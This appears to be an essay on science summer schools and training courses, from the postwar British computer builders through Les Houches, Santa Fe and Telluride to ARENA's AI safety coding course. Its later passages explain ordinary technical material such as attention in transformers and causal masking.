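The two men solved the memory problem without the lectures, but they were not completely cut off from American work. Williams had visited the Moore School, and one of the lecturers discussed a similar type of memory that the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory was investigating. The stored-program idea had also been circulating for a year in von Neumann's report. People could therefore get what they needed from Philadelphia without taking the course.

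### Why lectures may have been enough

Their work on radar had already given Wilkes, Williams and Kilburn most of the practical skills they needed to build a computer. Radar sets send out and detect very short pulses, and a computer is largely made of circuits that create, time and count pulses. A radar engineer in 1946 could build such circuits but did not know how to arrange them into a general-purpose computer. A lecturer could explain the arrangement with diagrams. By contrast, when Benzer took the phage course two years later, he could follow the theory but had to learn how to hold a pipette.

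The mathematician Alan Turing had produced a detailed plan for a computer at the National Physical Laboratory by the end of 1945, before the Moore School had begun to organise its course. But the laboratory had no electronics staff and was still looking for engineers the next summer. Its first machine did not run until 1950. The shortage of engineers was probably not the only reason for the delay, but it suggests that a good design was of limited use without people who could build it.

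A hands-on course would also have been impossible in 1946, because nobody had built a stored-program computer, so nobody could demonstrate how. The students had to discover some of the know-how themselves. For example, a stray electrical pulse that causes a harmless flash on a radar screen can change a number in a computer's memory and spoil every result that depends on it. Wilkes said that all the early groups had to learn to deal with stray pulses, and he was surprised by how easily the next generation learned to do so.

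The Moore School was slow to publish the lectures, so for a time there was no good substitute for attending. The staff recorded them on wire, but the recorder often broke down, and some lecturers never wrote theirs up. The first two volumes came out in late 1947 and the last two on June 30, 1948, when the Manchester Baby was already working. Six of the 15 lectures in the final volume left no record.

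Von Neumann's report is therefore the main other candidate for the credit. It was available a year before the course, and reading it for one night convinced Wilkes. But few people had a copy, and Pendergrass's colleagues knew roughly what the Moore School was doing but had not seen why the EDVAC was important. A course was a good way to reach people like them. The school had also invited students whose employers could afford to build a computer, so part of the course's apparent success is a selection effect.

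Once the EDSAC was working, Cambridge needed people who could program it. Wilkes's laboratory held its first summer school in programming in 1951, and The Independent reports that a sizeable proportion of Britain's computer profession got its start there.

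## The physics summer schools at Les Houches, Varenna and Cargèse

In 1951 Cécile Morette (later DeWitt-Morette), a 28-year-old French physicist, opened a summer school of theoretical physics near Les Houches, a village in the French Alps. Students spent eight weeks there, mostly in lectures and discussion. Theorists need little more than paper, a blackboard and a library, so the lack of a laboratory matters less at a theoretical physics school than in a biology course.

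### What French physicists had missed

France had been early to quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles. Iliopoulos (2023), in *La physique théorique des hautes énergies en France*, counts Louis de Broglie's 1923 articles as the first fundamental ones on the subject. But French universities were slow to teach what followed, including quantum field theory, which describes how particles appear, disappear and interact.

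The security of academic life may have been partly to blame. According to *La redéfinition des métiers du physicien après la Seconde Guerre mondiale* (1994), French professors could work in relative isolation once they had a post, and had to prove themselves only to their colleagues. The war then practically destroyed French physics, as Bok and Zylbersztejn (2019) recall. The École normale supérieure, a Paris college that had trained many eminent physicists, opened a new physics building in 1937, and the building's first three directors all died in deportation.

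Morette described the effect on students in *Les Houches Summer School* (Europhysics News, 1969). Graduates who wanted to do research found that only experts could understand the published papers, and they had trouble finding anyone to explain them. As a student she had heard of a mysterious "Mécanique Ondulatoire" (wave mechanics, a form of quantum mechanics). She went to Dublin to find out what it was, and her teachers there included Schrödinger, whose book later drew Benzer to biology. She then went to Copenhagen and Princeton.

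*The Les Houches School of Physics becomes a historic site* (2022), from the Grenoble physics laboratory LPMMC, goes further and claims that nowhere in Europe offered advanced courses on such subjects. That is too strong, because Morette had found good teachers in Dublin and Copenhagen. Some students at her first session, from what one of them called "more favored" countries, also found parts of the basic teaching elementary.

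### How Morette started the school

Morette and the English physicist Freeman Dyson both reached the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in September 1948. Dyson had spent part of that summer travelling with Richard Feynman and learning his approach to quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons. He had then heard Julian Schwinger lecture on a rival approach at the University of Michigan's summer school, and later showed that the two were equivalent. Worcester, Faraone and Zaccai (2017), in *The Summer of 1954 and Paths to the Institut Laue-Langevin*, think Dyson's experience at Michigan quickly gave Morette the idea of a French school.

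Michigan had held summer schools from 1928 to 1941, with lecturers including Enrico Fermi. Morette's innovation was to hold hers in an attractive, isolated place instead of at a university. The school became her main project when the American physicist Bryce DeWitt proposed marriage to her.

Cécile Morette was a very effective organiser. Verschueren (2019), in *Cécile Morette and the Les Houches summer school for theoretical physics*, argues that she could build a large enough network of supporters, in France and abroad, only because of her upper-middle-class upbringing and the unusual course of her life. By June 1950 she was writing to a company that ran mountain hotels. On April 18, 1951, the University of Grenoble agreed to create the school, which opened that summer.

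### Eight weeks below Mont Blanc

Bryce DeWitt, whom Morette married, attended the first session and described it in Physics Today (1951). More than 200 people applied, and about 25, from eleven countries, got in. They lived in chalets and converted granaries. Lectures ran from 9.30 to 12.30, in French or English, and study groups or seminars took up most afternoons. At weekends the whole school went climbing. If there were lectures five days a week, each student could have attended about 120 hours of them, the equivalent of four hours a week over a 30-week academic year.

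The three longest courses covered quantum mechanics, quantum field theory and low-energy nuclear physics. They began with the foundations but moved quickly, because the school aimed to prepare students for independent research. Lectures were optional, but most students attended them.

Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, came every year in the school's early days and helped plan the programme so that it dealt with real problems. Fermi, who died in November 1954, came that year when he was already beginning to feel ill. He gave his time to anyone who wanted to continue the discussion after his lectures.

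Fees were low, and most students had scholarships. Luttinger (1952) noted in *A Report from Les Houches* that the French government's department of higher education paid for almost everything.

The Les Houches school began publishing its lectures in 1958. Before then, students often wrote them up, and the school kept typed copies. In 1954 Jean Lascoux and Jacques Mandelbrojt took the notes for Dyson's course on quantum electrodynamics. An English translation of the notes came out in 2011, in the second edition of Dyson's book *Advanced Quantum Mechanics*.

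### What Jacrot and de Gennes gained

Bernard Jacrot was one of the 30 students in 1954. He had recently begun research with neutrons at Saclay, the French atomic energy commission's laboratory near Paris, which had a research reactor.

Slow neutrons can show how the atoms in a solid move. A neutron passing through the solid may gain energy from a vibrating atom, equal to Planck's constant times the frequency of the vibration. An atom that vibrates ten trillion times a second can give a neutron about 0.04 electronvolts, which is easy to measure because the neutron typically started with only about 0.025.

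It was harder to work back from the neutrons to the atoms. Léon van Hove, a theorist at Utrecht, found a general way to do it. Suppose there is an atom at a certain point now. His function *G*(*r*, *t*) is, roughly, the average density of atoms at a displacement *r* from that point after a time *t*. The experimenter measures *S*(*q*, *ω*), the amount of scattering for each change in the neutrons' momentum (set by *q*) and energy (set by *ω*). Apart from a constant,

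*S*(*q*, *ω*) = ∫∫ *G*(*r*, *t*) e^(i(*q*·*r* − *ωt*)) d*r* d*t*

This is a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. It let physicists interpret measurements without first assuming a model of the forces between atoms. A similar function describes how one atom's magnetism relates to another's. This suited the Saclay group, which was especially interested in magnets.

Van Hove brought the manuscripts of his two papers to Les Houches while they were still in press. Worcester and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much anyone discussed neutrons that summer, because the brochure listed Van Hove's course only as "Quantum Mechanics". But Albert Messiah, a theorist at Saclay, remembered it as a full account of neutron scattering that "exactly fitted Jacrot's needs".

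The papers appeared in July and September 1954, so the Saclay group could soon have read them without the school. Jacrot stressed the personal contact with van Hove, which lasted. Pierre-Gilles de Gennes joined Saclay in 1955 to write a thesis on the theory of magnetic neutron scattering, in which he thanked van Hove for advice and discussions. Jacrot later became the first French director of the Institut Laue-Langevin, an international neutron laboratory in Grenoble.

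De Gennes, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1991, attended Les Houches in 1953 and called it "the most important two months of my life". Alain Connes, who won a Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, went there in 1970 for a session on mathematical physics. A presentation on Canal-U (2025), a French academic video site, quotes him as saying that he began to exist as a mathematician at Les Houches.

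None of these three men changed fields there. Jacrot already worked with neutrons, de Gennes was a young physicist who stayed in physics, and Connes remained a mathematician. Their testimony is good evidence that the school could speed up a career or give it clearer direction.

### Varenna, Cargèse and NATO

The Italian Physical Society opened a similar school at Varenna, on Lake Como, in 1953, and Morette gave a welcoming address. The two schools shared lecturers and some students. Fermi left Les Houches on July 17, 1954, and then lectured at Varenna, mainly about pions, short-lived particles he was studying in Chicago. The society named its school after him when he died.

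Varenna published its lectures sooner than Les Houches did. Fermi's Varenna lectures appeared in the Italian journal Nuovo Cimento in 1955, edited from recordings and students' notes, while the Les Houches archives have no copy of the lectures he gave there. Varenna also chose a specialised theme earlier, with its 1956 school on magnetism, which Jacrot attended.

Maurice Lévy, a French particle theorist, later founded the school at Cargèse, a village on the coast of Corsica. Like Les Houches, Cargèse was remote and beautiful, and Worcester and colleagues say many new European physics schools copied Les Houches in choosing such a setting.

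In November 1958 NATO agreed to pay for *advanced study institutes*, short research-level courses for scientists from different countries. The money helped support Les Houches, including its 1962 session on geophysics, according to Physics Today's *Summer Programs* (1962). Many courses at Cargèse were also NATO institutes. Les Houches's other foreign backers included the Ford Foundation and research agencies in Belgium, Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands.

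Morette complained that by 1969 these grants needed far more reports and justifications than they had 20 years earlier. Running the school may also have damaged her own research career. She told an interviewer for *Path integrals, Les Houches, and other adventures of Cécile DeWitt-Morette* (Physics Today, 2008) that one of her grant proposals was rejected in the 1980s with the comment that she was "busy raising children and doing administrative work".

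### Updating insiders and converting outsiders

A summer course can teach new ideas to people who will stay in their field, or it can bring in people from another field who then make their careers in the new one. The early sessions at Les Houches mainly did the first, because the students were young physicists who needed to learn modern physics.

By 1958 many European universities taught quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics well, so Morette gave each session a theme instead. She said physicists had asked for the themes, and she wanted to help experienced people who were too busy to study new subjects outside their immediate work. NATO's money cannot have caused this change, because NATO did not approve its programme until after the first themed session.

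Themed sessions could attract outsiders, since a physicist who knew nothing about the upper atmosphere could now spend a summer studying it. But they also attracted specialists. Kip Thorne, who went on to share a Nobel Prize for the detection of gravitational waves, came first as a student and later as a lecturer (Balian, 2018, *Cécile DeWitt-Morette*). He had already chosen to study relativity for his doctorate at Princeton.

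The 1965 Les Houches session, on high-energy physics, was for experimenters who already knew the field, and it taught them theory in a form they could use. The organisers added problem sessions so that participants could practise the calculations, according to Physics Today's *Les Houches 1965* (1964). They evidently thought that experimenters would not learn this from lectures alone.

### The biology session of 1969

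The clearest attempt to attract physicists to another field was the 1969 session on physical problems in biology. *News from the International Union for Pure and Applied Biophysics* (1968) announced that the session would tell physicists about biological problems to which their training could make "a novel contribution". The session was to last eight weeks and take at most 35 people, with support from NATO and the French atomic energy commission.

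The lectures became a 430-page book. It opens with Chantrenne's introduction to molecular biology, which covers respiration, photosynthesis and the genetic code. Other chapters cover subjects closer to physics, such as using X-rays to study mixtures of fats and water, which helps explain the structure of cell membranes.

George Feher's long chapter is on electron paramagnetic resonance, a method that many physicists would have known already. An unpaired electron in a magnetic field has two possible energies, and it absorbs microwaves whose frequency matches the difference between them. For a free electron the frequency is

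28 gigahertz × magnetic field in tesla

An unpaired electron in a field of 0.34 tesla therefore resonates at about 9.5 gigahertz. Inside a molecule, the electron's surroundings shift this frequency slightly. In an iron-containing protein such as haemoglobin, experimenters can use the shift to learn about the atoms around the iron. If a molecule has no unpaired electrons, they can attach a small chemical group that has one. A physicist who had used the method on crystals would have had to learn about proteins, but could have kept much of the equipment and theory.

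The session also included talks on the genetics of the phage lambda. The announcement mentions no laboratory work, so a physicist who wanted to experiment on lambda would still have needed something like the phage course. The organisers had invited Delbrück and Watson to lecture, but *Physical Problems in Biological Systems*, Hanahan's review of the book, mentions no chapter by either of them.

Hanahan, a biochemist, praised several chapters but thought the book failed as an introduction. It had no index, and its editors had done little to connect the chapters. He suspected the material had worked better at Les Houches, where people could discuss it in detail. The book apparently could not replace a course the way Cold Spring Harbor's cloning manual could for many readers.

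The session's effect on careers is much harder to judge. Neither the announcement nor the review names any students, and the list of participants that Worcester and colleagues cite covers only 1951 to 1967. The admissions committee also preferred physicists who knew some biochemistry and were already interested in recent biology, so if several students later became biologists, this selection would partly explain it.

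### Did Les Houches rebuild French theoretical physics?

De Gennes said the school had saved his generation of physicists, according to FMSH's *La science autrement*. Canal-U reports that he also claimed it had done more for science than the government had in forty years. The second remark is unfair, since the government paid for almost all of the school in its early years.

The school's best-known statistic is also weak evidence. Balian writes that 50 participants have won a Nobel Prize or a Fields Medal, but that number includes lecturers. Les Houches School of Physics' *Nobel Prizes and Fields Medalists* lists the years they came. Fermi, Feynman and Albert Fert already had their prizes when they came. Gerard 't Hooft and David Gross both came in 1975, after doing the work that won theirs.

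Verschueren warns that Morette deliberately built a mythology around the school. He thinks many of the historian Pnina Abir-Am's ideas about how scientists remember their past would apply to it, and suggests that the school's fiftieth-anniversary book could count as its collection of legends.

French physics was also recovering for other reasons. Yves Rocard rebuilt the physics laboratory at the École normale supérieure. The state created new professorships at Grenoble for Louis Néel, who worked on magnetism, and for two of his colleagues. Saclay offered young physicists jobs and a reactor to work with, which no summer school could do. After a government report in 1953, French universities began to offer a *troisième cycle*, postgraduate programmes for training researchers.

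In autumn 1962, four young graduates joined the small centre for theoretical physics at the École Polytechnique, an elite engineering college in Paris, and doubled its staff, according to a memoir from the college. They prepared for research by taking a postgraduate (*troisième cycle*) course in Paris. Morette had needed to go abroad for comparable training when she was a student.

The case for crediting Les Houches with the recovery of French theoretical physics is strongest for the years from 1951 to 1957, when few French students had an alternative. The school taught 25 to 30 students a year, or roughly 200 over that period, many of them foreigners. That is a small number, but French theoretical physics was small too, and some of the students, including de Gennes, later trained many others. The school probably brought the recovery forward by several years, but it could hardly have made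 it last without the new posts and laboratories.

Morette also helped her students get those posts. Verschueren found that she never hesitated to approach the head of French higher education directly on behalf of her protégés. A former student who became a professor might owe the job to the lectures, to the ability that had won a place at the school, or to a letter from Morette. A historian could trace everyone on the participant lists up to 1967, but knowing what became of the roughly 175 people the school rejected in 1951 would also help to separate these causes.

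## Project schools at the Santa Fe Institute and Telluride

The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, has run a Complex Systems Summer School since 1988. A complex system, such as an ant colony or a market, has many interacting parts whose combined behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone. Students attend lectures for about four weeks and form teams to study questions they choose. The Telluride workshop in Colorado began in 1994 and also mixes lectures with team projects, but its participants build chips, sensors and robots.

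These schools differ from courses that teach a technique, such as the yeast course, where students learned to dissect tetrads from someone who knew what a good result looked like. A physicist, a biologist and an economist who start a project together in Santa Fe may find that none of their fields has a standard way to answer the question. The Physiology course at Woods Hole also put students with different backgrounds on projects with unknown results, but its teachers supplied the ideas.

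### Four weeks in Santa Fe

George Cowan, the Santa Fe Institute's founding president, thought academic disciplines had become so isolated that they "seemed to be strangling themselves", according to *A breeding pool of ideas* (Brown, Murray and colleagues, 2021), a study of the institute's summer school. Stein (1989) published the lectures from the school's first session as *Lectures in the sciences of complexity*, which runs to 862 pages. The tenth session, in June 1997, drew 84 people (Gardiner, *The Santa Fe Institute's Complex Systems Summer School*).

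The *Report to the US Department of Energy 1998 Complex Systems Summer School* describes four hours of lectures and a one-hour seminar each day, although the printed timetable shows only three hours of lectures. In the first week, a mathematician lectured on turbulence and a social scientist on auctions and political parties. Later lecturers covered how groups of nerve cells represent information and how chemists can evolve new proteins in weeks. Participants had the rest of the day for discussions and projects, and could use computers and some experimental equipment. Most participants came from universities, but Toyota, Caterpillar and Hewlett-Packard also sent people.

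The school still includes many lectures. In his 2023 *Closing Remarks*, Feldman counted 47 talks and five panel discussions. Projects now run alongside the lectures throughout the four weeks, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Complex Systems Summer School* (2024).

Applicants in 2019 sent two letters of recommendation, a CV and a statement of their research interests. They needed some background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, though the school had begun to encourage applicants from other subjects. The institute does not publish its selection criteria. Of the 81 people who attended that year, 69% were students and 21% were postdoctoral researchers or professors. Their universities usually paid the fee.

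Some teams form around data that a participant brings from their own research, and others around an idea from a lecture or a conversation. In the first week of the 2019 school, participants wrote ideas on a whiteboard and signed up for the ones they liked. There are no rules about who can work together. Teams most often have four members, and people usually join more than one team. Each team gives a presentation and writes a paper at the end.

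In 2023 one team studied how plants grow side roots. It included people from a complexity institute in Vienna, a marine biodiversity institute and Boston University, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Program Overview*.

The study by Brown and colleagues probably began as a project at the 2019 school. Its five authors worked at five different institutions, in fields from environmental studies to psychology, and their data end with that summer. They copied information about 1,024 participants and 363 projects from the websites each class had used to organise itself. After removing unusable records, they had 823 participants and 322 projects from 2005 to 2019, with 2011 missing. They published the paper in February 2021, so if it did start at the school, they finished it about a year and a half after the four weeks ended.

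### Who worked with whom

Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether people chose teammates like themselves. For each participant, they calculated how far their collaborators were concentrated in one group. The measure is the sum of the squares of each group's share. If someone has four collaborators, two of them biologists, one a physicist and one a computer scientist, the result is

0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375

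Four collaborators from the same field would give a score of 1, and four from different fields would give 0.25. The measure doesn't include the participant's own field, so a physicist with four biologists scores 1 even though the team crosses disciplines. Brown and colleagues therefore also counted pairs, such as a physicist with a biologist.

They then kept the pattern of teams fixed and randomly shuffled the people among the places 500 times for each year. If the real teams were more concentrated than most of the shuffled ones, participants had probably favoured similar people, or at least been drawn to the same projects.

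The researchers found no clear pattern for gender, career stage, country of study or university prestige. Academic field mattered somewhat more. In seven years, collaborators came from the same field more often than expected by over one standard deviation (a measure of how much the shuffled results varied), and in three of those years by over two. Chance alone would produce a difference of more than one standard deviation in about two years out of thirteen. Brown and colleagues nevertheless list academic field in their conclusion among the factors consistent with random mixing, which does not fit their results.

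Pairs of mathematicians or statisticians were 1.56 times as common as expected, and pairs of engineers 1.22 times. Computer scientists worked with social scientists 1.12 times as often as expected. Social scientists were slightly less likely than expected to work with each other.

The study assigned each person by hand to one of 19 broad fields and treated any two different fields as equally distant. It counted a physicist and an engineer as no less mixed a pair than a physicist and an artist. The study suggests measuring the distance between fields in future work.

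The subjects of the projects did not match the fields of the people who came:

| Field | Participants | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 146 | 62 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 141 | 112 |
| Physical sciences | 136 | 11 |
| Computing | 86 | 45 |
| Engineering | 79 | 7 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 61 | 9 |

The 11 projects in the physical sciences averaged 4.5 members, or about 50 people in total, so at least 80 of the 136 physical scientists must have worked entirely on other subjects. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicists and mathematicians were applying their methods to social questions, as physicists do when they model crowds or the spread of disease. Physics topics may also have been too technical for mixed teams.

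This is good evidence that the school gets people to work outside their own field for a month, but it is little evidence about their later careers, because Brown and colleagues did not follow the projects or the participants after the summer. The class websites may list people who signed up for a topic and then dropped out, which would make the teams look more mixed than they were. People who apply to such a school are also probably keener than most scientists to work across disciplines.

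In *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, Zajdela and Landry (2026) studied the Scialog conferences, a series of small interdisciplinary workshops. Every type of interaction they classified was a highly significant predictor of who formed a team. They had no data on friendships or conversations, which may have mattered more than anything they measured.

### Building artificial nervous systems at Telluride

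Neuromorphic engineers build chips, sensors and robots modeled on the structure of animal nervous systems. A silicon retina, for example, partly processes images in the sensor itself, as an eye does.

Carver Mead of Caltech introduced the term "neuromorphic". According to the Telluride workshop's *History of Workshop*, enthusiasm for his early chips led to a two-day gathering in the mountains of California in 1993. Terry Sejnowski, Rodney Douglas and Christof Koch organised the gathering, having already helped start the computational neuroscience course at Woods Hole. That August, advisers at a US National Science Foundation (NSF) meeting in Washington recommended that the agency fund a hands-on workshop. The first took place in Telluride in July 1994. Koch and Sejnowski advertised the 1995 workshop as two weeks long in *Call for Participation in a Workshop on "Neuromorphic Engineering"*,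 but by 1998 it lasted three.

Bringing the equipment was a large part of the work. In 1998 the organisers loaded a rented truck in Pasadena with computers and chip-testing equipment from Caltech and drove it to a public school in Telluride. Robots and more computers came from Zurich and Maryland. Shamma, Cohen and colleagues write in their *Report to the National Science Foundation* that the organisers had to run heavy extension cords from six other rooms to get enough power.

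Researchers still brought their own hardware years later. In 2015 an IBM team came with its new TrueNorth chip to introduce it to other researchers, according to a guest post published by Modha (2015). A newcomer could use equipment that few laboratories owned and ask its designers for help.

A typical day at the 2003 workshop had lectures in the morning and projects in the afternoon and evening. *Report on the 2003 Workshop on Neuromorphic Engineering* (Cohen, Etienne-Cummings and colleagues, 2003) describes about 25 projects. In one, Mark Tilden led experiments with a colony of 200 toy robots. The robots all ran the same program, but small differences in leg shape greatly affected how they defended territory. This result might raise questions about bodies and behaviour for a biologist and about manufacturing for an engineer.

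The chips also needed a common way to communicate. A chip with thousands of artificial neurons cannot have a separate output wire for each one. In a system called *address-event representation*, every neuron has a number, and when it fires, the chip sends that number along a shared connection. The number identifies the neuron for the receiving chip, and its arrival time indicates when the neuron fired. At the 1998 workshop, participants developed a version that sent the numbers over a serial cable, and worked on a standard for the cable. Guy Rachmuth learned the system from its inventors in 2003 and realised that it was crucial to his research.

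### A robot that judges distance

Peter Asaro came to the 2003 workshop from philosophy of mind, the history of cybernetics and computer science, with no experience of electronics. His main project was a small wheeled robot, a Koala, that used *motion parallax* to find its way to a target. Motion parallax is the effect that makes nearby fences seem to rush past a moving train while distant hills barely move.

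If a sensor slides sideways at speed *v*, an object straight ahead at distance *d* moves across its view at a rate of about *v* ÷ *d* radians per second. The robot knows how fast it is moving the sensor and measures how fast the image moves, so it can work out the distance:

*d* = *v* ÷ image speed

If the sensor slides at 10 centimetres per second and the image of an object moves at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second, the object is 50 centimetres away. The image of an object two metres away would move at only 0.05 radians per second.

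The mechanism must not twist the sensor as it slides, because turning shifts the images of near and far objects by the same amount. With an unnoticed turn of 0.05 radians per second, the object at 50 centimetres could appear to be at 40.

Asaro first built a Lego device to slide the sensor, but the team did not use it. He then wired and programmed a small controller to run the scanning motor, operate the motion chip and send the chip's data to the robot. He also wrote the program that steered the robot. By the end of the workshop, he had learned to use an oscilloscope to look for faults in circuit boards, which was "completely outside" his previous experience.

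He also worked on three other projects, including a Lego replica of a robot designed by the ancient engineer Hero of Alexandria. His main complaint was that the first week's lectures were overwhelming. He also found the chip-design tutorial too time-consuming to combine with his projects, so he learned to use the chips but not to design them.

Other participants also wanted fewer talks and more time for projects. Some said projects were becoming more advanced each year and required more expert knowledge, which could make it harder for complete outsiders to take part.

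Personal comments in a report to a funder need some caution. Sven Behnke, another first-time participant, joked about having to write them, repeating a suggestion from 2001 that someone should build a machine to produce sincere-sounding testimonials from those in earlier reports.

### How many newcomers Telluride trained

Places were easier to get than those on Cold Spring Harbor's cloning course. The Telluride organisers accepted 32 of 76 applicants in 1998 and 26 of 68 in 2003, though in both years they said they had turned away good candidates.

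Of the 74 people who attended in 2003, 26 were accepted through the open call, 31 were invited speakers or visiting neuroscientists, and 17 were organisers or staff. The successful applicants therefore had plenty of experienced people to learn from. Outside funding came to $107,500, or about $1,450 per attendee, and participants paid a $275 registration fee. In 2026 the fee is $2,000, which covers part of the cost of housing and facilities, according to Johns Hopkins University.

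In a later project report to the NSF, the organisers said that 60 to 70 people attended each year and that about 40% were completely new to the workshop, which would be about 26 newcomers a year. Grantome's *The Telluride Workshop on Neuromorphic Cognition Engineering* reproduces the report.

The totals on the workshop's websites are much larger. According to one page, the workshop has trained over 2,000 participants, and according to its history page, it has brought together over 3,000 researchers. The history page also puts attendance at about 100 people a year before 2020, when the workshop went online and reached about 1,000. Even with 100 people a year, 40% of them new, 25 workshops would have trained only about 1,000 different people. The larger totals probably count people each time they came back, or include those who took part online.

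### After the workshop

Few teams could finish a serious project in three weeks. By 2003 Telluride's organisers had a separate NSF grant to help participants visit each other's laboratories and continue their work for up to a year. Participants could also use the money to collect the early results they needed for a larger grant application.

One lasting collaboration began at the 2001 workshop, where Jochen Braun of the University of Plymouth met Giacomo Indiveri of the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich. Braun studied attention through models of the brain and experiments on people. Indiveri had built chips with *winner-take-all* networks, in which artificial neurons compete until only the strongest remains active.

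Braun and Indiveri planned a system that would use attention to select what to learn, and use what it had learned to direct its attention. They intended to test whether it could follow one voice among several, or one pattern of movement among several overlapping ones. Braun thought that attention in the early stages of vision worked roughly by changing which neurons win a competition. For example, if three neurons receive inputs of 10, 9 and 4, and each suppresses the others, the first wins. If attention adds 2 to the second input, the second neuron wins instead.

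The European Union agreed to fund the project, which began in October 2002, a little over a year after the workshop. Cohen and colleagues doubted that anyone could have planned something so ambitious without the community that met at Telluride. But Braun and Indiveri had both already worked on attention, so the workshop made them collaborators without changing either man's field.

Participants at a more recent Telluride workshop also developed the Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation, a common format for models of artificial neurons. According to UC Santa Cruz, the format lets a researcher train a model with one software library and then run it on many systems. If enough people adopt it, it could become a standard for the field, as the seven phages did for phage workers.

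Former participants have started companies, including Nervana and Intan Technologies, and become professors at universities such as Stanford and Yale. These successes are weak evidence that the training helped, because the organisers chose people partly for their promise and influence. They looked for applicants with a practical interest in neuromorphic engineering, a background in the study of nerves or perception, the ability to teach others, or a position from which they could promote the field at home. They also accepted "very promising beginners", but most criteria favoured people who had already started.

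### Contacts and converts

A sceptic could say that project schools help scientists make contacts but lead few of them to change fields. Most participants go back to the department that paid for their trip, and they can write a paper with a new colleague without leaving it. At Telluride, most participants each year had attended before.

Santa Fe also attracts people who already know the subject. In the Santa Fe Institute's *This year's programs feature returning lecturers, and one 2nd generation SFIer* (2013), a Swedish doctoral student says he came because his father, his supervisor and a colleague had enjoyed their visits. He would probably have learned about complex systems without the school.

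The organisers' accounts contain two answers to this objection. One is that making contacts is a large part of the schools' purpose. Feldman told the 2023 class in Santa Fe that the aims were to introduce them to methods, give them experience of interdisciplinary research and connect them with future colleagues. He did not mention changing fields. Cohen and colleagues thought Telluride's most important feature was that it brought leading researchers together every year and led to unplanned collaborations.

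Some participants do change direction. The Santa Fe organisers routinely asked former students how the school had affected their careers. According to their *Report to the US Department of Energy*, many said it had helped them choose their present research, and some had discovered problems that changed the course of their work. Others had learned useful techniques, found postdoctoral jobs or written papers based on their summer research. The report gives no numbers for these outcomes, including how many students changed fields.

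Published projects are only slightly easier to count. The Santa Fe Institute says that projects often lead to manuscripts, while Telluride's project report to the NSF says this happens "in some cases". In 2003 Cohen and colleagues expected the results of the six projects they highlighted to be published, but they were writing only a few weeks after the workshop. Papers are probably more common than field switches, since a team can publish without anyone changing jobs.

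When the 2021 study came out, the Santa Fe Institute reported that Carrie Cowan, its director for education, said it was good to have some numbers alongside "a lot of anecdotal evidence that it's transformative". But the numbers measure who joined which team, not whether the school transformed anyone's career.

The class websites that Brown and colleagues used could help to fill this gap, because they list the names and fields of most participants and the titles of their projects. A researcher could look for papers based on the 322 projects, and compare each participant's field at the time with the subjects they were publishing on five years later. Some field switches would be hard to classify, since about 13% of the participants already fitted more than one field when they arrived. The researcher would also need a comparison group to estimate how many switches the school caused.

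## ARENA, a five-week coding course in AI safety

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches people to write code for AI safety research. Its eighth course ran in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026, and 26 people finished it. Participants spend four of the five weeks on set exercises, much as students on the phage course did, whereas participants at Santa Fe and Telluride mostly choose their own projects.

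### Five weeks in London

The optional first week covers neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal settings called weights. ARENA reports that 25 of the 27 people who started in May 2026 took that week.

The second week covers transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, and interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside. Participants build a transformer and then reproduce published findings about what particular parts of a model do.

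In the third week, participants study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They write programs that learn this way, then use people's preferences as the reward to change how a language model behaves.

The fourth week covers evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things, and how it tends to behave. Participants write a multiple-choice test and build an agent, a language model that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. They use Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute. ARENA rewrote its material on agents in 2025 to use Inspect, which it had come to see as the industry standard.

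The last week is for a capstone project. Most people choose a research paper and try to reproduce its results. Participants also hear career talks and can speak to former participants who now work in AI safety.

On a normal day, participants attend a morning lecture and then do *pair programming*, in which two people write one program together. Every evening they fill in a two-minute form, which an algorithm uses to match them with partners they work well with. Pairs that get stuck can message a teaching assistant.

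Participants in the 2026 course disagreed more about pair programming than about anything else, though many thought it the most valuable part. About ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, mostly for going too fast. Some participants got through only about half of the interpretability material.

### Building a small transformer

In one day's exercise, participants build OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 from scratch. The model's most important component is *attention*, which lets it use earlier words to predict the next one.

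The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. From each list it calculates three more, called the query, the key and the value. In Calvin University's *376 Lab 3*, the query stands for what a token is looking for and the key for what it offers other tokens. To score how relevant token *j* is to token *i*, the program multiplies the query of *i* by the key of *j*, number by number, and adds up the results:

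score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ ÷ √*d*

Here *d* is the length of each query. The program then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(*i*, *j*) = e^score(*i*, *j*) ÷ the sum of e^score(*i*, *m*) over all tokens *m*

The output for token *i* is the average of all the values, using these weights.

Suppose the training text is "the cat sat". The model has to predict "cat" from "the", and "sat" from "the cat". To save time, the program processes every position at once, so "sat" is already in the data when the model predicts it. The student therefore has to add a *causal mask*, which gives every later token a very large negative score.

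If the scores for "cat" are 1, 2 and 3, the weights are:

| | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| With the mask | 27% | 73% | 0% |

A student who forgets the mask gets no error message. Training seems to go unusually well, because the model learns to copy the next word. The problem appears only when the model has to write something new and produces nonsense, because it has no next word to copy.

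A careful student would notice sooner by checking the model's error, usually measured as the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an untrained copy that gives them all equal probability should have an error of about ln(50,257), or 10.8. Training lowers this, but GPT-2 itself only reaches about 3 on ordinary text. If the error of a student's model falls almost to zero, the model probably has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

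Other mistakes are harder to spot. A student might calculate the weights first and then set those for later words to zero. In the example, "the" and "cat" would keep 9% and 24%, which add up to only a third. In one TU Berlin exercise, students check that masked positions get zero attention, and this faulty program would pass. It would fail another TU Berlin exercise, in which students compare their output with a standard library's.

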